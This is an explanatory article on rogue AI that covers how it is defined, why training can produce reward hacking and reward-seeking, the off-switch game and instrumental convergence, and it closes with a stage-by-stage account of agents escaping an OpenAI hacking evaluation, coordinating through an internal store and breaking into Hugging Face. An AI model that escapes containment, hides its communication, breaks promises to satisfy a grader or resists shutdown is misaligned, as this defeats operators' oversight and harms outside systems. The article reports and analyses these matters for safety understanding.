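# Rogue AI systems: what it means for an AI to act against its operators, and whether other AIs could contain it

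## What counts as a rogue AI?

A rogue AI is a system that purposefully pursues something its operators have not authorised and would stop if they knew. Rogue AIs appeared in fiction long before engineers could build one. In the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the spaceship's computer, HAL, treats the crew as a threat to the mission and kills them. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on AI as an insider risk, takes its title from HAL's polite refusal to open the doors to the last astronaut.

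The term "rogue AI" moved into the news in July 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, with no human attacker involved. The Economist, in *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* (2026), likened the event to a science-fiction film. One proposal is to set other AIs to guard against such systems. People have applied the term loosely, to a stolen model, a chatbot under an attacker's influence, an agent that cheated on a test and a machine that might end humanity. Whether the proposal could work depends a good deal on which of these is meant, because guards that would help against one may be useless against another.

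### Models, agents and the people who run them

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote out. A language model takes in text and produces text. It stores what it has learned in its weights, a very long list of numbers. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs turn into outputs (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The weights are saved as computer files. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, or run a thousand instances at once, and deleting one copy does not affect the others.

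A model that only produces text cannot do much on its own. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools. Software gives the model a task, runs each command the model writes, and returns the result so the model can write the next one. This loop can run for hundreds or thousands of rounds without a person reading any of it. The agent can install programs, send messages or log in to websites as it works.

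Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside. An agent's commands may run on a different machine from the one that holds its weights, so it can break out of its sandbox and do damage elsewhere while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Headlines about AI "escaping" tend to leave unclear whether an agent got out of its sandbox or its weights left those servers.

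The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and has the authority to direct it and switch it off. This is often the developer, the company that trained the model. But if a bank rents access to a developer's model and builds a customer-service agent on it, the bank is the operator and its customers are the users.

Developers do not write a goal directly into a model's weights. Early in training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Developers then have it attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They control the score, but it is only a stand-in for what they want. If the score for a programming task is the number of automatic checks the software passes, the model can raise it by writing good software or by tampering with the checks. In *How Rogue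 AIs may Arise* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio compares this with the letter and the spirit of the law. Society wants companies to supply useful goods without doing harm, but it can only instruct them to maximise profit within the law, and companies find the loopholes.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI pursues and what its developers or operators intend. It is a disposition, whereas going rogue is a behavior, so a misaligned model with no tools may never go rogue.

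### Definitions by harm, by permission and by boundary

Bengio defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". Bengio considers the most likely cases to be goal-directed systems, which set and try to achieve their own goals, possibly as steps towards a goal that a human gave them. A superintelligent system of this kind would count as potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.

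Bengio's definition suited its purpose at the time, which was to argue for precautions against machines that did not yet exist. He judged the language models of 2023 to have little or no agency. The definition has two drawbacks for classifying actual conduct. It excludes small incidents, since an agent that breaks into one company's database may not endanger a large fraction of people. It also includes machines that obey their operators. In the simplest scenario Bengio describes, a few genocidal people deliberately build an AI that meets the definition, and they are the ones who would need to be stopped.

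METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, does not include harm in its definition. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, defines a rogue deployment as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". METR then asks whether agents have the means, motive and opportunity to start one. The definition is easy to apply because a company can look up which agents are running and who approved them. Read literally, though, it would also cover agents that an engineer started and forgot to turn off. METR's assessment of motive, rather than its definition, takes account of what the agents themselves were doing.

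Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* defines the same term earlier and more widely, as any deployment of a model without the safety measures. The cause may be an AI that hacks its data centre and hides what it runs there, an AI that copies itself to unmonitored servers, a human thief, or an employee who skips the safety steps out of laziness. Redwood, a research group that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, separates internal deployments, inside the developer's own data centre, from external ones, on hardware that the developer does not control. This breadth is sensible for planning security, since many of the same measures stop both a thief and a model, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether an AI acted against its operators. The security company Trend Micro's use of "Rogue AI" has the same problem, because it includes systems whose protections an attacker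 has subverted.

Oliver Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) distinguishes four types by the boundary the system crosses: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's computers, as criminals and computer worms have done for decades. Breaking out means leaving the developer's containment. Both have happened, and Sourbut uses the Hugging Face intrusion as the running example. Full escape and insider infiltration remain hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby". Full escape resembles Redwood's external deployment, in which the weights end up on someone else's hardware. Insider infiltration resembles the scenario in *I'm Sorry Dave*, where an AI that an organisation trusts causes harm to achieve its goals.

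Sourbut worries that without such distinctions people will overreact to some incidents and dismiss others. Headlines from 2026 support this concern. Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, found that they mixed an agent that exploited its containment, an evaluation that people had misconfigured, a failure in how one piece of software trusted another, and a controlled study with a decoy. In three of the four, Miner places the weak point in ordinary computing infrastructure. Identifying the weak point does not settle whether the AI was acting against anyone's wishes.

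### "Loss of control" in law

Legislators have mostly written about loss of control. SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, uses the idea in its definition of "catastrophic risk", among other places. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

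The other is in the list of "critical safety incidents", which a developer must report to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The list includes loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury, so an agent that escaped its sandbox and hurt nobody would not meet that clause. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring. It requires no injury, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it does not count if it happened in a test designed to provoke it. The act defines "model weight" and "property" but not "loss of control", and the phrase "developer or user" leaves open what follows when the two want different things.

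In the European Union, the term "loss of control" appears in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits companies with the most advanced models to take several steps before a model goes on the market: identify and analyse systemic risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce them if they are not. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), an appendix to the code names four categories of risk for particular attention, including loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A Commission press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, uses the phrase "loss of control over the model".

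Both legal terms describe people's loss of control. They are broader than "rogue" in one way, because people can lose control of a system that is merely malfunctioning. They are narrower in another, because an agent can act against its operator's wishes without the operator losing much control. For example, the agent may quietly do something forbidden on a machine that the operator could switch off at any minute.

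### Three tests

A definition useful for judging whether AIs could contain other AIs must identify rogue conduct at any scale, before the damage is done. An AI goes rogue when it acts without authorisation, does so purposefully rather than through malfunction, and does something its operator would stop if informed. This definition draws mostly on METR's idea of permission and Bengio's idea of goal-directedness.

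The authorisation test excludes harm that an AI is ordered to do. An AI that spies on dissidents because a government told it to is not rogue under this test, however bad the result. AIs that do harm by obeying their owners pose a different problem.

The test is hard to apply when instructions are vague. OpenAI's agents got into Australian and US government databases after failing at their assigned tasks. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, objects that they did something unexpected that nobody had restricted. If authorisation means the absence of an explicit ban, Higgins is right and the agents pass the test. But no operator can list every computer an agent must leave alone, and OpenAI had no authority to permit entry to a government's database. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) has a better measure, "overreach", which is how far an agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended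 scope and boundaries. These include limits that anyone giving the task would have taken for granted.

Sometimes the operator makes the mistake. If a company orders an agent to attack a practice target but accidentally points it at a real one, the agent is still following its orders. A commentator quoted in Fortune (2026) took this view of one set of incidents at Anthropic, saying the agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

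The people in charge of an AI may also disagree. Suppose the bank orders its customer-service agent to write threatening letters, and the agent refuses because its developer trained it to. The developer has allowed that refusal. Suppose instead that the developer has secretly trained the model to send it the bank's data. The bank would object, but the model is still serving a human master, the developer. A workable rule is that conduct counts as unauthorised when nobody with authority over the system has allowed it. The developer has authority within its published limits, the operator within the developer's limits, and the user within what the operator permits. Secret backdoors belong with the problem of AIs loyal to an owner.

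The purpose test separates rogue conduct from breakdowns. A system acts purposefully when it picks steps because they lead to some outcome and tries another way when one fails. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes an OpenAI model in internal use that spent roughly an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox. The search was aimed at posting a proposed code change publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, in violation of an explicit instruction. It is hard to attribute an hour's search for a way through a barrier to a glitch.

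Shorter episodes are harder to interpret. A single deleted folder could be a slip or a step in a plan. An agent may also erase a live database because it believes the database is a test copy. The agent acted on purpose, but its goal was within bounds, so it is better to call this an error. The word "knowingly" therefore matters in METR's measure. By the count of the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, METR catalogued 44 incidents of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions, which are better evidence of rogue behaviour than a list of accidents would be. METR also rates how far an agent tried to avoid detection, since erasing its traces is fairly good evidence that an agent was working around an objection it could predict.

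Whether an AI counts as rogue also depends on where its aim came from. If an intruder supplied the aim and the AI just carried it out, the AI was the intruder's tool and should be called "hijacked" instead.

The last test is whether the operator would stop the system if they knew what it was doing. This excludes unauthorised actions that the operator would welcome. For example, most operators would be pleased if an agent sent to fix one fault in a program also fixed a second. The test also excludes shortcuts that the operator knows about and tolerates. A system that can no longer be stopped still meets this test if the operator would choose to stop it.

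This definition is hard to apply because it depends on a decision nobody has made yet. "Informed" has to mean accurately informed, because an operator whom the AI has misled may tell it to carry on. People within a company may also disagree. A product team may like an agent that cuts corners and delivers early, while the security team would shut it down. The reasonable choice is to go by the decision of whoever has the authority to switch the system off, though in some cases that decision will be unclear until somebody asks them.

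### Six cases

| Case | Unauthorised? | Purposeful? | Would the operator stop it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program crashes | Yes | No | Yes | Not rogue: a malfunction |
| An outsider tricks a chatbot into giving forbidden answers | Yes | Only in the outsider's service | Yes | Not rogue: hijacked |
| A model openly refuses an order | Usually not | Yes | The operator already knows and keeps control | Not rogue, unless it resists correction |
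| A model secretly reports its operator to the police | Yes, unless the developer's rules allow it | Yes | Almost certainly | Rogue, even if the report is true |
| An agent cheats on a task | Usually | Yes | Usually | Rogue in its means, often on a small scale |
| An agent copies itself elsewhere | Yes, unless copying was the task | Yes | Yes | Rogue |

The crash clearly doesn't count as rogue behavior. The tricked chatbot doesn't count either, because its conduct depends on the attacker's message and returns to normal without it. Trend Micro uses the term more broadly and would call this chatbot rogue, which is a natural choice for a company that sells protection against attackers. The distinction matters for containment because a human adversary is doing the planning in this case.

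Open refusal alone doesn't make a model rogue, though it can look like rebellion, as HAL's famous refusal does. The operator can still rephrase the order, retrain the model, use another one or do the job by hand. But a model that is ordered to shut down and acts to keep itself running is rogue, because it is working against the operator's decision.

In the police report case, suppose the operator really is committing fraud and the model, without being told to, secretly emails the evidence to the authorities. Many people would applaud. In the findings that open SB 53, the California legislature describes protections for human whistleblowers as a key instrument of transparency. The model still meets all three tests, because "rogue" describes a system's relation to the people who run it, regardless of who is right. An operator who cannot predict when a model will act in secret has a control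 problem even when the model's judgement is good, and the model would have the same capacity for secret action when its judgement was bad.

Specialists disagree most about cheating. The Hugging Face intrusion began as a test of hacking skill, and Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had done what it was asked: "It's not gone rogue. Its way out of it was to cheat, basically." This fairly describes the agent's aim, which came from its operators, but leaves out the means. A builder who forges a safety certificate to finish on schedule is also pursuing the client's goal, but the client never agreed to the forgery. Olle Haggstrom (Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*) calls the same incident the clearest warning shot so far because it shows AI nearing catastrophically dangerous levels of agency and intelligence. The two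 assessments are compatible, since Woodward is describing what the agent was trying to achieve and Haggstrom what it was able to do.

It is useful to distinguish rogue methods from rogue goals because the evidence for them differs so much. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

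An agent that copies itself elsewhere is the clearest case in the table and the one that fits Redwood's and Sourbut's categories most directly. Even so, an engineer may have assigned the agent to move a model to a new server. Escape also takes more than copying, because a copy of the weights does nothing until it has computers to run on.

### Neither consciousness nor malice

The tests don't require an AI to bear a grudge, although the word "rogue", which ordinarily means a scoundrel, suggests one. An AI agent "pursues" an outcome if its steps converge on that outcome and change when something gets in the way. Similarly, when a chess program gives up a bishop in order to win six moves later, players call this a plan without supposing that the program feels anything.

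Serious harm does not require ill will either. Bengio imagines someone asking an AI to fix climate change and getting a virus that decimates humanity, because the instructions didn't make clear what counts as harm and people were the main obstacle to the goal. He compares this to existing corporations, which may pollute and pay the fine because the fine is cheaper, even though nobody who works there wants to cause harm.

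Some critics think that reports of rogue agents implicitly attribute minds to them. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, Newport objects to researchers who publish selected clips of an agent's written reasoning as if they revealed a sentient being with malicious intent. Models are trained on many stories about AI running amok, and Newport thinks a model is more likely to be adding phrases from those stories to its outputs afterwards. That is a good reason not to infer motives directly from the text. The objection doesn't apply to the log of commands that the agent executed, which a defender can use when trying to keep the agent out of a database.

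Higgins has a more practical complaint, that talk of rogue agents lets companies such as OpenAI avoid blame. But calling an agent rogue doesn't settle who is to blame, because the operator chose the task, the tools and the network connection, and decided how closely to monitor the agent.

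## Why would an AI act against the people who run it?

An AI goes rogue only if it has an aim its operators would reject, but it need not resent them. Researchers usually give four explanations. First, training may reward the wrong behaviour. Second, training may reward the right behaviour but still leave the system with a goal that goes wrong in unfamiliar situations. Third, almost any goal gives a system some reason to gather resources and keep running, whatever its operators prefer. Fourth, a person may build or release a dangerous system on purpose. These explanations can combine. For example, a system with a slightly wrong goal may resist correction because correction would keep it from reaching that goal.

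### Rewarding the wrong thing

Reward hacking means getting a high score in training or testing in a way the designers did not intend. It arises in reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model's attempts are scored. If a model that is learning to program happens to tamper with the automatic checks on its code and scores well, training strengthens whatever produced the tampering, so the model tampers more often in the next round of attempts. Developers may not notice, because the score rises just as it would if the model were learning to write better software.

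*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments with small loopholes. Language models learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests, to overclaim that their answers were correct, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to manipulate an exposed score field. Sometimes a model's normal performance held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts also became harder to remove once learned.

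Penalising rule-breaking during training may not prevent it, because the agent can learn to avoid detection. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the agent completes a hard task 30% of the time within the rules and 80% of the time by breaking them. It gains 10 points for success and loses 20 if caught. If the monitor catches 15% of violations, breaking the rules earns 8 − 3 = 5 points on average, against 3 for obeying them. Doubling the detection rate to 30% reduces the average for breaking the rules to 2 points, so obeying them becomes better. But the agent is still learning, and its highest-scoring attempts include violations that the monitor missed. Once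 it has learned to evade the monitor well enough to push detection below 25%, breaking the rules again earns more on average than obeying them.

Baum argues that under these conditions, training favours treating a safety rule as an obstacle to get around rather than as evidence of what the designers want. It can also favour motivated reasoning, even if nobody scores the reasoning itself, because reasoning that concludes "this is allowed" leads to actions that score well. Separate training in good conduct may not fix the problem, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to respect the rules in one and ignore them in the other.

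Baum offers this argument about incentives as an explanation of the Hugging Face intrusion. Establishing that the agent actually faced such incentives would require details of OpenAI's training. The argument does explain how a model could describe a safety rule correctly when asked and then break it during a task.

The extreme case is "wireheading", a term from experiments in which an animal presses a lever that delivers pleasure directly to its brain, and neglects to eat. Bengio suggests that an AI might find a way to control its own reward. It would then prioritize maintaining that reward over the goal its designers intended, and would have a reason to act against people who might cut the reward off.

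### Learning the wrong goal from the right score

Better scoring would not remove the whole problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that learned to run to the right through the levels of a video game instead of collecting the coin that earned the reward. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, "get the coin" and "run right" earn identical scores, so training on those scores can't distinguish them. The difference shows only when someone moves the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent still jumps over obstacles and avoids enemies, but it does so in pursuit of the wrong goal, which makes it more worrying than an agent that simply breaks down in a new setting.

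Each RL environment has its own regularities, but all of them have a grader, the process that assigns the score. A model could therefore learn to do what the grader rewards instead of what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model with either goal behaves the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

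To separate them, the researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, changed what models believed. They had a language model generate thousands of news articles, memos, screencast scripts and other documents from a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one thing and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then does what it thinks the grader likes, its belief about the grader must be affecting its choices. Most of the tests were about trivial points of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, where a model would have little other reason to prefer either option. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and choose whatever it thought the testers wanted.

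They first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It mostly identified the right party, although the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. They then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken during an RL run for capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little between snapshots, which makes it unlikely that later snapshots had just become better at absorbing documents.

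The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the job.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

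The late snapshot is more honest than the earlier one when it believes that honesty is to its advantage. An operator who tested it only under that condition would conclude that further training had improved it. The same pattern appeared when the task required falsifying regulatory reports.

Training in reward hacking had a related effect. The researchers compared an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. On one point of style, the original shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version trained to cheat shifted by 86. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. Cheating on particular tests seems to go with a broader sensitivity to the grader's preferences, though the strength of this effect varies a lot between models.

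These results concern coding tasks and unreleased snapshots, and the promise test closely resembled situations in the planted documents. The results also may not carry over to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after RL. One guess is that Olmo's training was too short or too narrow to produce the trait. For now, the evidence for a rising trend comes mainly from o3, though a separate OpenAI study found that models' explicit reasoning about grading and oversight also increased during capabilities-focused RL.

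Theoretical work suggests that whether an AI becomes reward-seeking might depend on how varied its training is. In a reinforcement learning (RL) run with a thousand kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced only there, while a habit of working out what the grader will reward is reinforced on all of them. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to show that, with enough variety in training, reward-seeking reasoning comes to dominate even if it starts out very rare. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes.

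*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) goes further with a framework called trait selection decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test claims they have mostly just argued about. The team checked the framework empirically across several RL pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. This complicates the standard remedy for a misgeneralised goal, which is more varied training. Moving the coin around teaches an agent to pursue the coin, but it doesn't discourage an agent that pursues whatever earns reward.

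RL can also improve a model's behaviour. OpenAI trained models on realistic situations that called for truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction. These models did better than a baseline trained with the same computing power on over 80% of more than 50 independent benchmarks. This is good evidence that RL doesn't inevitably corrupt a model, but weaker evidence about the model's motives, since a reward-seeking model that recognises an alignment benchmark would also do well on it.

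### Why different goals lead to the same conflict

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that even an AI with a seemingly harmless goal, such as getting a high score or running properly, might threaten people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his book *Superintelligence*. Their claim, known as instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek some of the same means. Money, computing power and information help with most projects. So does continuing to exist, and so does keeping one's present goal, because an agent with a new goal will stop working towards the old one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates the point about survival with a robot sent for coffee, which can't fetch it if it has been switched off.

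The robot in this example has a reason to stay on only because it has to be running to deliver the coffee. It has no fear of death, and would shut itself down if that were the best way to complete the task. A programmer could leave out any instinct for self-preservation and the robot would still have that reason to stay on.

Bengio suggests that an AI might turn most of the planet into computing infrastructure because more computing helped with the goal people had set. He also suggests that a military AI told to destroy an enemy's computer networks might come to treat the enemy's people as obstacles. Both examples assume an extremely capable system that pursues its goal without limit, but the same reasoning applies on a small scale to an agent that disables a monitor because the monitor keeps interrupting its work.

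### The off-switch game

Whether an agent has reason to let people switch it off depends on what it believes about its own goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this with a game between a human and a robot. The robot wants to do what is best for the human but may be unsure what that is. It moves first. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the switch.

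Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to its action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to its being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who always judges correctly, the human permits the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does better by its own estimate if the human has a working off switch.

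Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in general. Deferring to a rational human avoids the expected harm of acting immediately, which is 0.4 × 20 = 8 in the example, and keeps the expected benefit that switching off would lose, which is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot's incentive to defer is the smaller of these two amounts, so it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes of the action.

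If the robot is instead certain that the action is worth +10, acting immediately and deferring to a perfect human are both worth 10, so the robot gains nothing by asking. If the human wrongly presses the switch one time in ten, deferring is worth only 9 on average, and the robot does better by disabling the switch. The same arithmetic applies to intermediate levels of certainty, assuming the human errs equally often in both directions.

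| Robot's probability that the action is good (+10, otherwise −20) | Value of acting immediately | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Value of deferring to a human who errs one time in ten | Human error rate above which deferring no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 (switching off is better, at 0) | 6 | 4.6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 7.9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

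A robot that is 99% sure will override a person who makes mistakes more than about 2% of the time. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But a robot that has become certain of the wrong thing will override its operator by the same reasoning. A later paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), likewise finds that a robot has less incentive to defer when it is certain and knows the human is irrational.

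The result also depends on the robot caring about the human's interests. If it cared only about its score, the human's decision would carry no useful information about whether the action was worth taking, and the robot would have reason to prevent a shutdown that interfered with its score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when the human's decision is uninformative in this way, waiting for it is never better than the better of the other two options. Their game specifies an AI that would accept shutdown, but training a language model to meet that specification remains an open problem.

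### Does an AI need a drive to dominate?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, thinks this worry confuses intelligence with ambition. He argues that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as a social species in which status paid off, and that machines have no such history, so greater intelligence gives them no reason to want power. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a 2016 post in which LeCun wrote that an AI takeover would need a system "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable". He argued that building one would take a series of stupid engineering mistakes, like making a 1,000-horsepower car with no brakes.

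LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a wish to rule. Bengio agrees with him that survival instincts come from evolution, and wants engineers to avoid building them into AI. But Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that the concern was always harm as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, not malevolence. The off-switch game also weakens the comparison with a car, because the danger doesn't depend on an engineer forgetting the brakes. An agent that takes its objective as given, the ordinary kind in AI research, has a reason to disable its off switch when people make mistakes.

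Muehlhauser's reply works only if instrumental convergence is strong enough that most agents would pursue resources to the point of disempowering humanity. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has established this. It does not follow from the claim that most agents would find some extra resources useful, and Thorstad argues that the mathematical theorems about power-seeking do not prove it either. Most people would like more money, but few rob banks, because they have other values, the risk is high and there are usually easier ways to get money. An AI that learned moderate aims along with human norms might be similarly restrained.

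This seems to me the better of the two objections, or at least the harder one to answer from theory alone.

Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that the restraints on a would-be bank robber are partly external, so a system that could take resources easily and without getting caught would need stronger internal restraints than most people ever do. They can also point out that going rogue takes far less than disempowering humanity, since an agent that bypasses one safeguard to finish one task already meets the definition. METR's findings fit this weaker claim, since they include overreach to finish tasks but no known attempt to seize lasting power outside artificial scenarios.

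### People who build one on purpose

Someone could also make an AI dangerous on purpose, which Bengio considers the fastest route to a rogue AI. Anger, hatred, cults and psychosis already lead some people to violence, but individuals rarely have the means to kill on a large scale. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare material and a lot of money, whereas anyone with enough hardware can download a model whose weights are public and give it a goal in plain language. As a joke, someone has already instructed an agent called Chaos-GPT to destroy humanity, but it was not capable enough to do any harm.

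An AI that obeys its maker's orders to kill can become rogue later, though it isn't rogue while it obeys. If someone releases a system with instructions to survive at all costs, it has a reason to resist everyone, including that person if they change their mind. Safety training offers little protection here, because the builder can skip it.

### Bengio's argument, premise by premise

Bengio's 2023 argument combines these routes. He first hypothesizes that brains are biological machines, so a machine can have human-level intelligence. Someone who rejects this must believe either that the brain contains something supernatural or that intelligence depends on the material it runs on. He then hypothesizes that a computer with human-level learning ability would generally surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read far more than any human can. Developers already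 know how to train goal-directed systems with reinforcement learning, so Bengio concludes that someone could build an autonomous, goal-directed superintelligence.

By Bengio's definition, such a system is potentially rogue unless its goals guarantee human well-being. This is a weak claim, because "potentially" covers many systems that would never do any harm. Bengio concludes that, because nobody yet knows how to provide that guarantee, people could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they know how to build superintelligence.

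Bengio's argument starts from premises about brains and computers, but it depends mostly on two others. The first is that alignment will remain unreliable. He points to two decades of unsuccessful research and adds that a large difference in power may amplify a slight misalignment. The second is that someone will build the system and let it act. He cites malicious builders and competition, which rewards companies and armies for giving their systems more autonomy. A reader who expects alignment to be solved, or governments to restrict the most powerful systems, can accept the premises about brains and computers and still reject the conclusion.

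Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* later broke the risk into four probabilities. A is the chance that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman AI. B is the chance that, given A, someone deliberately gives such an AI a catastrophic goal. C is the chance that, given A, someone gives it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is the chance that existing defences prevent a catastrophe anyway. The overall risk is A × (1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)) × (1 − D).

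With invented values of 0.8 for A, 0.1 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.9 for D, the risk is about 3%. Eliminating malicious builders lowers it only to 2.4%, because accidents could still happen. Lowering D from 0.9 to 0.5 raises it to about 15%. With these values, the risk depends much more on how well people can defend themselves than on whether anyone wants to cause a disaster.

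## What have AI agents already done against their operators' wishes?

In the largest known case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents that had got out of a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI took almost two weeks to realise that the agents had got out. The incident is among the best documented, because both companies have since published detailed accounts and OpenAI let outside investigators read more than a thousand transcripts of what the agents did and wrote.

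### From a missing file to a break-in

Agents left the first unauthorised messages while working on tasks that they had no legitimate way to complete. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that required files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. One of the few things it could reach was Artifactory, an internal store from which agents download software packages, and it left a file there in a failed attempt to get out through the store. Four days later, another agent lacked a file that it needed and left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Agents that came across such notes began to write their own, and the store became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to work in isolation.

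By 26 May some agents had used the store to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. At about this time, an internal team noticed an agent using both the store and the board in this way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next serious alarm did not know that the board existed.

On 11 June OpenAI began training an experimental model that it never intended to release. This "highly persistent" model could benefit from messages that earlier models had left, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a reconstruction based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using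 the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic made the store stop working. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a fresh copy, which also erased the board. Testing resumed on 7 July.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must use a known weakness in a target program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with some of the usual safeguards off, to measure their full ability. On 8 July one agent concluded that its task was impossible, found a new way to leave messages in the store, and asked for ideas. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting there, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood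 Research.

By the next day the agents had internet access and had taken over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. They used the program as a base. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the web. On 11 July they exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access in several groups of machines. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

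Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know whose. The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI's own agents had meanwhile turned back to its network, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster. Unusual activity that day triggered an alert, which led OpenAI to start investigating.

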